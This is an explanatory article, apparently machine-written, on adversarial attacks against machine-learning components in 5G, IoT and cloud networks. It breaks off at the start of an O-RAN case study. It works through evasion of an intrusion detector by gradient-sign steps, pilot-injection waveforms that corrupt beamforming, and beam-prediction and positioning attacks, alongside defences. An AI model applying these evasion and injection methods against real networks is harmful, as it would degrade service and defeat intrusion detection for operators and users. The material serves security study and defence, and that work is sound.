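# How machine-learning models widen the attack surface of IoT, 5G and cloud systems

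## Where learned models sit in IoT, 5G and cloud systems, and how they can be attacked

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing rules by hand. Mobile operators, makers of connected devices and cloud providers use these models to estimate radio conditions, forecast traffic, flag intrusions and interpret sensor data. A *learned component* is any part of a system whose behaviour comes from a fitted model. An attacker can mislead a learned component through its inputs, corrupt the data it learns from, or copy it. A system's *attack surface* is all the points where an attacker can feed something into it, change it or take something out, and each learned component adds more of these points.

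The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday and industrial objects, such as meters, cameras and pumps, that have sensors and a network connection. Many send their data to cloud services over 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. The industry body 3GPP writes the 5G standards and publishes them in numbered releases.

Attacks on learned models are older than 5G. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first corruption of training data to 2006. The target was software that generated detection signatures for computer worms. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues observed that very small changes to an input can flip a neural network's output. In *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens*, Usama, Mitra and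 colleagues (2020) warned that the mobile networking field was adopting deep learning across 5G with little scrutiny of how it widened the attack surface, and they demonstrated attacks on three radio models.

### One sensor reading, from a pump to the cloud

A vibration sensor on a factory pump might send a reading every few seconds. A small model in the sensor, or in the gateway that gathers traffic from many devices, may check each reading before it goes further. The model might flag values that do not fit the pump's history, or it might work as an intrusion detection system (IDS), which is software that flags hostile traffic or behaviour. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, recommend light filtering near the devices and anomaly screening at the gateway. They also explain that the devices are hard to trust because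 they often run on batteries, with little memory and few security updates, and because an attacker may be able to pick one up, alter its firmware, replay its old data or feed its sensor a false signal.

The sensor's modem then transmits the reading. The sensor is now user equipment (UE) on the network, like a phone. Walls and vehicles reflect and scatter its signal, so the base station must estimate how the radio channel changed the signal before it can recover the data. That estimate is called channel state information (CSI). A conventional receiver computes it with fixed signal-processing formulas, while a learned receiver uses a neural network instead. Other models on the air interface predict the best antenna beam for a device, the device's location, or how the channel will have changed by the time the base station uses a CSI report.

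The base station is part of the radio access network (RAN). The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, has a design for building the RAN from open parts made by several suppliers. The design splits the base station into a radio unit at the cell site, a distributed unit and a centralised unit, and adds two controllers above them, each called a RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). Neither controller handles the vibration value itself. What they receive is the trace that its transmission leaves in the network's key performance measurements (KPMs), such as load, throughput and signal quality. Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, describe how the applications on the two controllers divide the work:

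- xApps run on the near-real-time RIC, in loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. They take in KPMs from the distributed and centralised units and send control actions back over the same interface.
- rApps run on the non-real-time RIC, in loops longer than 1 second. They draw on historical data from the whole network, pass policies down to the xApps, and can manage the training of the models that xApps use.

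Researchers have also proposed dApps, which would run alongside the distributed and centralised units and react in under 10 milliseconds to data too large or too urgent to send to a controller.

The reading travels from the base station to the 5G core, where one function forwards user traffic towards the internet and another manages each device's data session. A third, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), collects data from the rest of the core and returns predictions. *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (Shafiei Ardestani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a working NWDAF built on open-source core software. In this system, the forwarding function reports each device's traffic at a set interval, such as every second. The NWDAF stores the reports and runs a model on them. The session manager periodically checks the results and ends the session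 of any device the model has marked as abnormal. Nobody approves this step, so if the model wrongly marked the pump's sensor as part of an attack, the factory would lose its readings until the session was restored.

The reading finally reaches a cloud service, where another model might estimate when the pump's bearings will wear out. The service answers customers' queries and may keep the reading to train the next version of the model. In federated learning, the reading stays at the factory. Each device or gateway computes an update to a shared model from its own data, and a server combines the updates.

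By this point, learned components have received one event as a vibration value, a radio waveform, a change in cell measurements and a line in a traffic record. An attacker who controls the sensor can influence all four, while one with a transmitter in the car park can influence the waveform and, through it, the cell measurements.

### What operators run in late 2026

3GPP completed Release 19 at the end of 2025 (Shafi, Larsson and colleagues, 2026, *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G*). Its specifications for models on the air interface cover beam management, positioning and the prediction of channel state information (CSI) over time, but not CSI compression. For compression, the phone would run one half of a model to shrink its CSI report and the base station would run the other half to restore it, so two companies' products would need matching halves. Gao, Wu and colleagues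 (2026), in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, note that 3GPP left this to later releases and supplies neither a standard dataset nor a reference model. Release 20 is now under way. The standard specifies the signalling around a model, including performance monitoring and a fallback to conventional methods, and each supplier trains its own model.

Suppliers have moved ahead of the standard in cases where a model can work inside their own equipment. The most active area is products labelled AI-RAN. One is a learned scheduler, which predicts radio conditions from moment to moment and sets how densely to pack data into the signal. The table gives the companies' own results, published by Ericsson (2026), SoftBank (2026) and Deutsche Telekom (2026) and, for the New York trial, reported in TechRadar's *'This is a wow moment'*. Spectral efficiency is the amount of data carried per unit of radio spectrum.

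| Operator and supplier | Learned component | Setting | Reported gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile US, Ericsson | Scheduler | Large-scale trial on live traffic | Close to 10% in spectral efficiency, up to 15% in downlink throughput | Ericsson |
| SoftBank, Ericsson | Scheduler | Validation on the commercial 5G network | Up to about 25% in spectral efficiency, up to about 50% in downlink throughput | SoftBank |
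| T-Mobile US, Ericsson | Beamforming | New York City at peak hours | 12% in spectral efficiency, 16% in downlink throughput | TechRadar |
| Deutsche Telekom, Nokia, NVIDIA | Uplink channel estimation | Laboratories in Bonn and Oulu | 10–15% in uplink throughput | Deutsche Telekom |

SoftBank's figures are maximums, so they are not evidence that the scheduler worked better in Japan than in the United States. T-Mobile did not disclose how many sites the New York trial covered. Still, the models in the first three rows all acted on a commercial operator's network. Tomás (2026), in *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*, says around 15 Ericsson customers are in live AI-RAN deployments or trials.

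Nokia is at an earlier stage. Nokia (2026) plans pilots of its platform for the end of the year and commercial sales in 2027, and cites a gain in spectral efficiency of more than 20%. TelecomTV's *Nokia bangs louder on the AI-RAN drum* reports that this figure comes from internal testing under controlled conditions. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (24-30 Oct 2026)* (2026) reports that O2 has started a live trial at Paddington station in London, and an October release from Nokia (2026) describes a run on Elisa's live network in Helsinki. Companies also use "AI-RAN" for ordinary radio software that runs on AI chips, and a site of that kind may contain no learned component in its radio processing. T-Mobile, Nokia and NVIDIA completed a call through such a site in October but published no figures on what any model contributed.

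Some rApps are already in routine use. Rakuten Mobile has rolled out RIC applications across its whole commercial network in Japan, and its sister company, Rakuten Symphony (2026), says the integrations include third-party applications. The energy-saving rApps forecast each cell's traffic and act on the forecast "without human supervision", according to a Rakuten Symphony executive. Rakuten says this cuts energy use by 20%.

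Evidence from elsewhere is more limited. TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test* reports that AT&T, Vodafone, Telstra and Swisscom were early adopters of Ericsson's platform for rApps. The article, which is mainly about a trial of language-model agents working with such applications, also quotes an analyst who says few suppliers have shown production-level rApps on O-RAN interfaces. In a survey by Omdia (2026), 13% of respondents from mobile operators said their company was actively deploying the O-RAN architecture in its production network.

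Van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam (2026) surveyed 50 large operators in January 2026 for *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations*, a study that Ericsson commissioned. The operators expected the volume of automation delivered through rApps to more than triple in two years. An engineering lead at a North American operator said that when a site fails, the system tilts the antennas of neighbouring cells to fill the gap, and staff let it run.

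Most published work on the NWDAF is at the prototype stage. Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues found that nearly all earlier research versions produced predictions that no other function acted on.

### What a model adds that a hand-written rule does not

Attackers evade hand-written rules too. If a gateway blocks every device that opens more than 100 connections a minute, an attacker who knows the rule can open 99. But an engineer can read that rule, work out exactly what it lets through and decide whether to accept that.

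A model learns that boundary from past data. An IDS trained on last month's traffic separates normal from hostile activity based on that traffic, including any that an attacker contributed. Gao and colleagues illustrated how strongly models depend on their training data in an experiment without an attacker. They trained models for CSI feedback on channel data from one simulator and tested them on data from another that represents radio propagation differently. Performance dropped sharply, but further training on data from the second simulator recovered most of the loss. A model can therefore do well in every test its supplier runs and still depend on patterns that do not hold where an operator installs it.

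Outsiders also supply some of the inputs. A base station has to accept signals from the devices in its cell, and an IDS inspects traffic from strangers. False CSI can misdirect a beam, and false measurements can cause an xApp or rApp to make wrong decisions. Attackers can also feed false inputs to hand-written rules, but a rule typically compares a few fields with fixed limits. A model may combine hundreds of features, and small changes in many of them can add up to a large change in the output.

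It is also impossible to list all of a model's errors in advance. If a detector takes 20 measurements and each can have only 10 values, it has 10²⁰ possible inputs, and checking a million of them per second would take about three million years. Engineers therefore test only a sample, which leaves attackers free to search for errors among the untested inputs. Cryptographers can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues observe that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, so the evidence for most defences is that they appear to work in practice.

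Finally, the model itself is worth stealing. Its owner paid for the data and computation used to train it, and it may reveal information about the people or machines the data came from. A thief can also test attacks on a copy for as long as necessary without sending suspicious queries to the real system.

### Four kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

The NIST taxonomy classifies an attack by the stage of the model's life when it happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to stop a service from working, to make it produce wrong results, or to obtain information its owner wants to keep private. Capabilities include control over the training data, the finished model's inputs, its parameters or its source code. The weakest capability is query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive the answers.

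*Evasion* means making a model give a wrong output while it is in use by changing its input, without changing the model itself. For example, malware on the pump's sensor might send out stolen files in small, evenly spaced packets so that the gateway's IDS scores the traffic as normal.

*Poisoning* happens earlier, during training, so the model is wrong from the start. The same malware could raise the sensor's traffic a little each week, until an IDS retrained on recent data treats the higher level as normal. In federated learning, the attacker can send the server a false update without altering the training data, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. They also use the term when a supplier tampers with a model before delivering it.

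A *backdoor* is a poisoning attack that makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. An IDS with a backdoor could catch every attack in its acceptance test but ignore any traffic with a particular sequence of packet sizes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control data both in training, to plant the trigger, and in use, to present it. A malicious contractor hired to train the model can instead plant the backdoor through the training code.

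*Model extraction* means building a copy of a model. NIST treats it as a breach of privacy carried out through queries, in which the attacker collects enough of the model's outputs to train an imitation. An attacker can also copy a model by measuring the power draw or radio emissions of the chip that runs it, or by reading the file in which a device stores it. The original keeps working, so its owner may not notice. A *surrogate model* is an attacker's own imitation of a target, used to prepare attacks on it.

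The taxonomy also includes energy-latency attacks, in which the attacker submits inputs that make a model use unusual amounts of time or power. This would matter for a battery-powered sensor or a controller with a 10-millisecond deadline. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform beneath a model to conventional security taxonomies. In a working network, attackers can also get in through that platform, because every model depends on libraries, file formats and chips that have their own flaws.

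What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much they know about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. NIST's definition assumes full knowledge, including the training data, architecture, settings and any defences. Few real attackers know all this, though an insider at a supplier or someone who has extracted the model file from a stolen device could come close. Researchers assume full knowledge to test how a system performs in the worst case. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has no such knowledge and can at most send queries to the model. *Grey-box* attacks fall between the two, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

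Keeping a model secret gives it limited protection, because an input designed to mislead one model often misleads another. Usama and colleagues tested this with a learned radio link, in which neural networks act as transmitter and receiver. They designed interference using full knowledge of one link, then added it to the channel of a second link whose model they treated as unknown. The second receiver's accuracy fell from 95% to nearly 80% during the attack and recovered afterwards. The two links shared an architecture, which is about the most favourable case for transferring an attack, so the result does not show how well the interference would work against an unrelated design.

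### The arithmetic of evasion

Write the input as a list of numbers x, one for each feature, and the model's output as f(x). The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attack may make. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single feature, so ε = 0.1 allows each feature to change by up to 0.1. For radio signals, transmitted power is often a more natural measure. Usama and colleagues instead define the problem as finding the smallest δ that produces the attacker's chosen output.

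Trying changes at random is slow. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a shortcut, the fast gradient sign method. During training, a loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far the output of a model with parameters θ is from the correct label y. The gradient of that loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, gives the effect on the loss of a slight change in each feature. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every feature by the whole budget in the direction that increases the loss:

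x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack needs only one gradient calculation. A white-box attacker computes the gradient on the target model, while a black-box attacker can compute it on a surrogate model, though the result may not transfer to the target.

A detector with three features makes the step concrete. Let the features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, be a device's connection rate, the share of its traffic that goes to known servers, and the variation in its packet sizes. The detector multiplies them by the weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, adds the products and a bias of −0.4, and flags the device if the score is above zero. A hostile device has the features (0.6, 0.2, 0.5):

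0.8 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.13

The detector flags it. The attacker wants a lower score, and for a linear model the gradient sign step simply moves each feature against the sign of its weight. With a budget of 0.1 the device opens slightly fewer connections, sends slightly more of its traffic to known servers and varies its packets slightly less. Its features become (0.5, 0.3, 0.4):

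0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.03

The device passes. The score fell by 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.16, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. A budget just over 0.081 (0.13 / 1.6) would have been enough.

The direction of the changes matters more than their size here. Moving each feature up or down by 0.1 gives eight combinations, and only this one gets the device past the detector. The gap between random and worst-case changes grows with the number of features. With 100 features, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, random moves of 0.1 typically shift the score by about 0.05, while the worst combination shifts it by 0.5. A detector can therefore appear stable in a test with ordinary noise even though a deliberate change of the same size would defeat it.

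For a linear detector, the gradient sign step is the worst case. A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so one large step may miss the worst case. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

*Adversarial training* brings the attack into the training process, so that the model learns from attacked inputs with correct labels. Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training chooses them for the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

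minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The method is also called min-max training because the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Computing the inner maximum exactly for a neural network would take too much computation, so engineers approximate it with gradient steps in every round of training. These steps slow training, and how well the model resists attacks depends on how good the approximation is. The training also protects only against the kind and size of change that the engineers chose beforehand.

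In the linear case, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. The lowest score an attacker can give a hostile input is its ordinary score minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training favours smaller weights and a wider gap between hostile and harmless inputs, though the data often do not allow both. An engineer could catch the altered device by raising the bias from −0.4 to −0.36, which lifts its score from −0.03 to 0.01. But every harmless device that used to score between −0.04 and 0 would then set off an alarm. Vassilev and colleagues point out that detectors of this kind need a low rate of false alarms as well as a very low rate of missed attacks.

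## Radio signals that mislead models in the phone and base station

A model on the air interface takes its input from an antenna, which picks up whatever anyone nearby transmits. An attacker with a transmitter nearby can therefore send it input without a password or a compromised device. Encryption does not prevent this, because it protects only the higher layers of the cellular protocols. Noubir (2024) points out that the physical layer, which carries the radio signals, and the layer that schedules them have neither encryption nor integrity protection.

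The attacker gives up some control in return. Against the three-feature detector in the previous section, the attacker picked a change δ and the model received exactly x + δ. Over the air, the attacker picks a waveform, and distance, walls and vehicles alter it before it arrives:

received signal = channel × pilot + attacker's channel × attack waveform + noise

The *pilot* is a known signal that the base station sends so that phones can measure the channel. At 2 GHz one wavelength is 15 centimetres, so moving the phone by a few centimetres changes how the attacker's signal combines with the legitimate one. Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security*, describe two further difficulties for the attacker, who receives a different version of the input from the one the model gets and has to guess the model's output from what the network transmits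 next.

### From the pilot to the beam

Many networks use separate frequencies for uplink and downlink, so the base station cannot work out the downlink channel by listening to the phone. The phone has to measure the channel and report it. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated a learned version of this process, with a 32-antenna base station and a single-antenna phone:

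1. The base station sends pilots from all its antennas, each on its own set of frequencies.
2. The phone compares what arrived with what it knows the base station sent, and estimates the channel. The estimate has 27 delay values for each of the 32 antennas, or 864 complex numbers. This step uses a fixed statistical formula and no neural network.
3. A neural encoder in the phone compresses the estimate into 104 values.
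4. The phone rounds each value to one of four levels, which takes two bits. The whole report is 208 bits long.
5. A neural decoder in the base station turns the bits back into a full description of the channel.
6. The base station uses this description to adjust the signal from each antenna so that the signals add up at the phone. This forms the beam.

A checksum protects the bits sent between steps 4 and 5 well against transmission errors. The phone attaches it to the report, and the base station recalculates it and requests the report again if the two values do not match. But the checksum only detects whether the bits changed on the way. If an attacker corrupted the pilots in step 1, the phone encodes a wrong estimate and attaches a valid checksum, which still matches at the base station because the bits arrive unchanged. A digital signature would not help either, since the phone would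 sign the wrong bits.

This makes the pilots a better target than the report. Zhai and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which attacks on the link between encoder and decoder were ineffective under the conditions tested. *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback* (2020) simulated a white-box attack that did serious damage, but the simulation altered the encoder's input directly, without calculating what an attacker would have to transmit to cause that change.

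### An attack on the pilots

In the study by Zhai and colleagues, the attacker also has 32 antennas and transmits while the base station is sending its pilots. The attacker has white-box knowledge of the encoder and decoder and knows the pilot sequence, the estimator's settings and the rounding rule, but does not know the current channel between the base station and the phone.

The perturbation budget is a limit on transmitted energy. If X is the pilot signal and Z the attack signal, both summed over all antennas and the whole pilot period, then

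‖Z‖² ≤ 10^(η/10) · ‖X‖²

At η = −4 dB, the attacker may transmit about 40% as much energy as the pilots contain, and at 0 dB, the same amount.

Because the phone's estimator is linear, the attack shifts the estimate by an amount that depends on the attack waveform and the attacker's channel, not on the legitimate channel. An attacker can therefore prepare the waveform in advance. Zhai and colleagues trained a neural network, the generator, that turns random numbers into a waveform and scales it to fit the energy limit. During training, they drew thousands of simulated channels, passed each attacked pilot through the whole chain and adjusted the generator to increase the error in the base station's final reconstruction. Once trained, the generator needs only statistics of the attacker's channel, such as its average strength, the direction of the phone and the balance between direct and scattered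 signal.

The researchers measured error as the energy of the difference between the true and reconstructed channels, divided by the energy of the true channel. At η = −4 dB, the generator produced an error of 0.84 dB (about 121%), while random noise of equal transmitted energy produced −10.31 dB (about 9%). The report under attack was therefore worse than no report, since a base station that assumed a channel of all zeros would have an error of 100%.

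The table shows the study's results converted to percentages. They are averages over three training runs, for an attacker whose direct path to the phone carries ten times the power of the scattered paths. The data rate is the rate an idealised beam would achieve, in bits per second per hertz of spectrum.

| Signal added to the pilots | Error in the phone's estimate | Error in the base station's reconstruction | Data rate |
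|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 8% | 3.29 |
| Random noise | 2% | 9% | 3.28 |
| Copy of the pilots | 0.7% | 8% | 3.29 |
| Noise beamed at the phone | 53% | 36% | 2.99 |
| Fixed waveform designed to mislead the estimator | 366% | 66% | 2.66 |
| Fixed waveform designed to mislead the whole chain | 195% | 115% | 2.42 |
| Generator designed to mislead the whole chain | 191% | 121% | 2.43 |

Random noise is a weak baseline in this comparison because it spreads in all directions and most of it misses the phone. Noise beamed at the phone is a fairer baseline. It arrived with within about 0.1 dB of the energy of the generator's waveform but caused less than a third as much reconstruction error, so the difference comes from the waveform's shape.

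Comparing the two fixed waveforms helps separate the effect of the neural networks from that of the estimator. The waveform designed against the estimator did almost twice as much damage to the phone's estimate, but the one designed against the whole chain did more damage at the base station, where it matters. The encoder and decoder evidently filter out some errors and let others through, and an attacker who knows the models can aim for the errors that get through. The study did not test the same attacks on the conventional reports that phones send today, so it does not show that learned feedback is more vulnerable.

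The generator depends heavily on a direct path from the attacker to the phone. When the attacker's signal reached the phone only by reflection, the error fell to about 14%, because no part of the channel stayed the same from one draw to the next. An attacker who knew the exact channel at that moment could still push the error to 134%. The exact balance of direct and scattered signal is less important to know. A generator trained for a weaker direct path still caused an error of 160% in the strong-path case at η = −2 dB, compared with 192% for one trained for that case.

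### What adversarial training recovers

As a defence, Zhai and colleagues used adversarial training on the encoder and decoder and left the estimator unchanged. In each round, they updated the generator twice to strengthen the attack, then updated the encoder and decoder once on an equal mix of clean and attacked pilots. They then froze both networks and trained a new generator against them. An attack designed for the old networks understates what an attacker could do to the new ones. In the −4 dB case, the old generator caused an error of 44% on the defended system, while the new one caused 59%.

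Against these re-optimised attacks, the defence lowered the error by 2.40 to 3.79 dB across six combinations of channel and power, which means it removed between 42% and 58% of the error energy. A good deal of damage remained:

| Attack energy, strong direct path | Error without defence | Error with defence | Data rate without defence | Data rate with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 dB | 121% | 59% | 2.43 | 2.59 |
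| 0 dB | 291% | 137% | 1.68 | 2.25 |

The data rate without an attack was 3.29. At −4 dB, the defence halved the error but recovered less than a fifth of the lost data rate. At 0 dB, the defended report still had a larger error than an all-zero guess, though the defence recovered about a third of the lost rate. The 291% figure is uncertain because the three training runs behind it varied widely.

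A lower reconstruction error can come with a lower data rate. Training on attacked pilots alone at 0 dB produced a lower error than the mixed training, but also a lower data rate. A beam depends on the direction of the reconstructed channel, and a reconstruction can have a smaller total error while pointing further from the phone. An operator who chose between defences on reconstruction error alone could therefore pick the one with the lower data rate.

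With equal training time, defending the networks at −4 dB raised their error when there was no attack from about 6% to 9%. The researchers also trained a separate pair of networks for each combination of channel and attack power, but an operator would not know either in advance.

Protecting the pilots would address the problem earlier in the chain. *Active Eavesdropper Mitigation via Orthogonal Channel Estimation* (Marti and Studer, 2023) proposes pilots that only the legitimate parties know, to counter an eavesdropper who interferes with the pilots to draw the beam towards itself. Secret pilots would also deny a pilot-injection attacker some of the information the attack requires, though neither study tested them against that attack.

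### How realistic the attack is

White-box access is the hardest requirement to meet, because the attacker would need both halves of the model, probably from two different suppliers. Zhai and colleagues did not test an attacker using a surrogate model instead. Their test with a mismatched channel changed only the balance of direct and scattered signal, so the attacker still knew the direction to the phone. That direction would be harder to know if the person carrying the phone were walking.

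Synchronisation, which means getting the attack waveform to arrive during the pilot period and on the right frequencies, is less of an obstacle. Dino, in *From Passive Sniffing to Active Signal Injection*, achieved this kind of alignment with a small software-defined radio, a transmitter whose signal processing runs in software. Erni, Kotuliak and colleagues (2026), in *5Gone*, did something similar on the uplink with an ordinary computer and a software-defined radio. Their system read the base station's instructions to a phone and transmitted in the phone's place within 343 microseconds. They tested it on seven phone models, including on public base stations with the operator's permission. The pilot-injection attacker, however, also needs 32 antennas transmitting a precisely shaped waveform together, which neither experiment required.

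The pilot-injection study is entirely simulated. It assumes that the channel doesn't change while the phone measures and reports it, and that the attacker's link to the phone is as strong on average as the base station's. The attacker's link could be stronger if the attacker is near the phone, or weaker if there is a wall between them.

No phone is exposed to this exact attack today, because 3GPP has left two-sided CSI compression to later releases. Release 19 does cover models that predict future CSI, and these also depend on channel measurements that the phone makes from pilots. Zhai and colleagues did not attack those models.

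### Comparison with plain jamming

Attackers can disrupt a radio link with a jammer, which transmits interference and requires neither a learned component nor any knowledge of the network's models. *Jamming attacks in 5G wireless networks* (Forssell, Björkegren and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical handheld jammer puts out 1 watt per frequency band, and externally powered ones reach 10 watts or more. Jammers are cheap, though illegal in most countries.

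Pilot injection needs energy only during the pilots, but its power limit is set relative to the base station's transmission, and 40% of a powerful base station's output is far more than a handheld device can supply. In free space, an attacker at a tenth of the base station's distance from the phone needs a hundredth of the power to produce an equally strong signal there. Even so, the attack requires much more demanding equipment than jamming does.

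The stronger argument for pilot injection is stealth. A noise jammer raises the received power and the error rate. In laboratory tests in *Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks* (2026), added noise caused retransmissions and a growing share of failed data blocks, until the base station had to adapt its modulation. With pilot injection, the CSI report arrives intact and the base station transmits normally but in a poor direction. Forssell and colleagues note that detectors that rely on signals received by the base station may miss interference on the downlink, where this attack happens. The network would have to rely on phones' measurement reports to detect it. Zhai and colleagues did not test their attack against a detector, so its stealth is plausible but unmeasured.

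Timed noise can also be stealthy, as tests on real phones show. 5G base stations regularly leave certain frequencies silent for a moment so that phones can measure interference. The Dino attack located these gaps and transmitted noise only in them, for one symbol (less than a tenth of a millisecond) every 20 milliseconds. The phones therefore measured high interference and requested fewer parallel data streams. On a private 5G network with a Google Pixel 6a and a Samsung Galaxy S25 as targets, the attack cut the link from four streams to one and the download speed in a speed test from roughly 240 to about 70 megabits per second. The error rate stayed extremely low throughout.

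That is a loss of about 70%, whereas pilot injection at −4 dB cut the data rate by 26% in simulation. The set-ups differ too much to rank the attacks directly. In Dino's test, the attacker's equipment was close to the phone, and interference power beside the phone rose by 28 dB. But Dino's attack needed only one cheap radio, with no model or training, so an attacker who wants to slow a phone down has little reason to attack a model instead.

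Other recent attacks are similarly selective. *When the UE Turns Adversary* (2026) describes a compromised phone that passes the base station's scheduling messages to an external jammer, which then jams only chosen uplink transmissions. In *Jamming Attacks on the Random Access Channel in 5G and B5G Networks* (2026), the attacker repeatedly sends the short signal that phones use to request a connection, raising the base station's noise threshold until it no longer detects genuine requests. Erni and colleagues replaced a single early message in each connection attempt and could block more than 400 attempts per second in one cell. Models therefore add little to an attacker's existing ability to deny service. They are more useful to an attacker who wants to cause a particular wrong decision, such as a badly chosen beam or a false position.

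### Beam prediction

At high frequencies, base stations use narrow beams and have to find the right one for each phone. Trying them all takes time. With a learned predictor, the base station tries only some beams, and the model uses the signal strengths the phone measured to predict the best beam from the full set. An attacker who alters those few measurements can change which beam the model picks.

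*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction in 5G* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic attack. In its simulation, the model used measurements of 12 beams to choose among 24. The attacker knew both the model and the exact signal strengths at the phone, and used a gradient step like the one in the previous section, scaled to a power limit. When the crafted perturbation had between a ten-thousandth and a hundredth of the received signal's power, it lowered accuracy much more than random noise did. At higher power the two were comparable, so crafting the perturbation mainly helps an attacker who has to transmit at low power to avoid notice.

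The same researchers also designed an attack that steers the model towards the worst beams. A phone loses little of its data rate on the second-best beam but can lose most of it on one that points the other way, so measuring only the model's accuracy understates the harm.

The most recent work concentrates on defence. In *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders*, Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) place a second neural network in front of the beam predictor, train it to turn altered signal strengths back into clean ones, and then retrain the predictor on its output. In simulation, accuracy stayed at 85% across different perturbation budgets, and performance on clean inputs did not suffer. The defence beat defensive distillation, an older technique that trains a model on another model's softened outputs, by 15 to 20% on average. The tests covered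 black-box and semi-white-box attackers. The 85% may not hold against an attacker who knows the cleaning network in full, since the CSI defence became much less effective when Zhai and colleagues re-optimised their attack.

*Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) compares the model's internal response to a new input with its responses to training examples, and chooses the beam that the most similar examples support. A low score indicates that the input resembles nothing in the training data, and the base station could then try more beams.

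### Positioning and sensing

A network can also use a model to estimate a phone's location from the way its signal reaches several antennas. Gao and colleagues explain that, under Release 19, this model can run in the phone, in the base station or in a location server in the core network. If it runs outside the phone, the attacker may be the phone's owner.

*Attacking and Defending Deep-Learning-Based Off-Device Wireless Positioning Systems* (2022) examines an attack in which a phone alters its own transmissions so that the network computes a wrong position. The phone still complies with the standard, and the effect on its service is small. The researchers tested the attack on channel data measured in an outdoor cellular network and an indoor wireless LAN, which is stronger evidence than a purely simulated channel but weaker than a live attack. Their motive was location privacy, since a phone's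 owner has no control over a position that the network computes. A driver who wants to hide a tracked vehicle could use the same technique.

Here the phone itself transmits the signal the model analyses, so the attacker, unlike the one in the car park, does not have to synchronise a second signal with it.

Future networks may also use reflected signals as radar. *Practical Blind Full-Frame Replay Attacks on OFDM-Based ISAC Systems* (Bartoletti, Focarelli and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that an attacker can record a complete radio frame and replay it to create false objects and hide real ones. The attacker needs no synchronisation or knowledge of the signal's structure, and the attack does not disrupt communication. Training a model to resist small perturbations would not stop this attack, because the replayed frame is a genuine signal sent at the wrong time.

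One safeguard is to keep a conventional method alongside the model. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025) backs a learned model for antenna-array signals with a classical statistical test and reports, based on theoretical analysis, that the test is highly robust to adversarial interference.

### Spectrum sharing, an early example

Some of the first attacks on learned components in 5G targeted spectrum sharing. In the United States, commercial networks may use the band from 3,550 to 3,700 MHz but must leave a channel when a radar needs it. Sensors monitor the band for radar, and Sagduyu and colleagues considered a system in which a neural network classifies the signals the sensors receive.

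An attacker can observe when a 5G base station transmits and use those observations to train a surrogate model that predicts successful transmissions. The attacker then jams either the data or the sensing period at the predicted times. Jamming the sensing period takes less energy because it is shorter, and is harder to notice because the base station itself makes the wrong decision. In tests, both attacks significantly reduced 5G throughput.

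In one defence, the 5G system deliberately made a small number of wrong decisions, chosen to spoil the data the attacker uses to train the surrogate model. These errors also make the system itself less accurate. *Spectrum Cognition* (2025) proposes combining learned and physics-based models by majority vote, so that misleading one model is not enough, but it also warns that robust defences often reduce accuracy or speed.

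## Falsified measurements in the controllers of open radio networks

xApps and rApps do not receive radio signals. They read measurements that other equipment has taken, processed and stored, so an attacker can mislead them by changing a number anywhere along that path. Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, made an early study of the threats to these models and graded attackers by what they can access and what they know. Mayhoub and colleagues list the routes open to an attacker today. Hijacked phones can report false values, an intruder can tamper with data on the links between components, and a malicious xApp or rApp can alter data inside the controller.

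### From the base station to the shared database

Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, built a small radio network in a laboratory, with one device, one base station, a jammer and a near-real-time RIC. The RIC ran an xApp that decides whether a jammer is interfering with the device's uplink. A measurement passes through the system in six steps:

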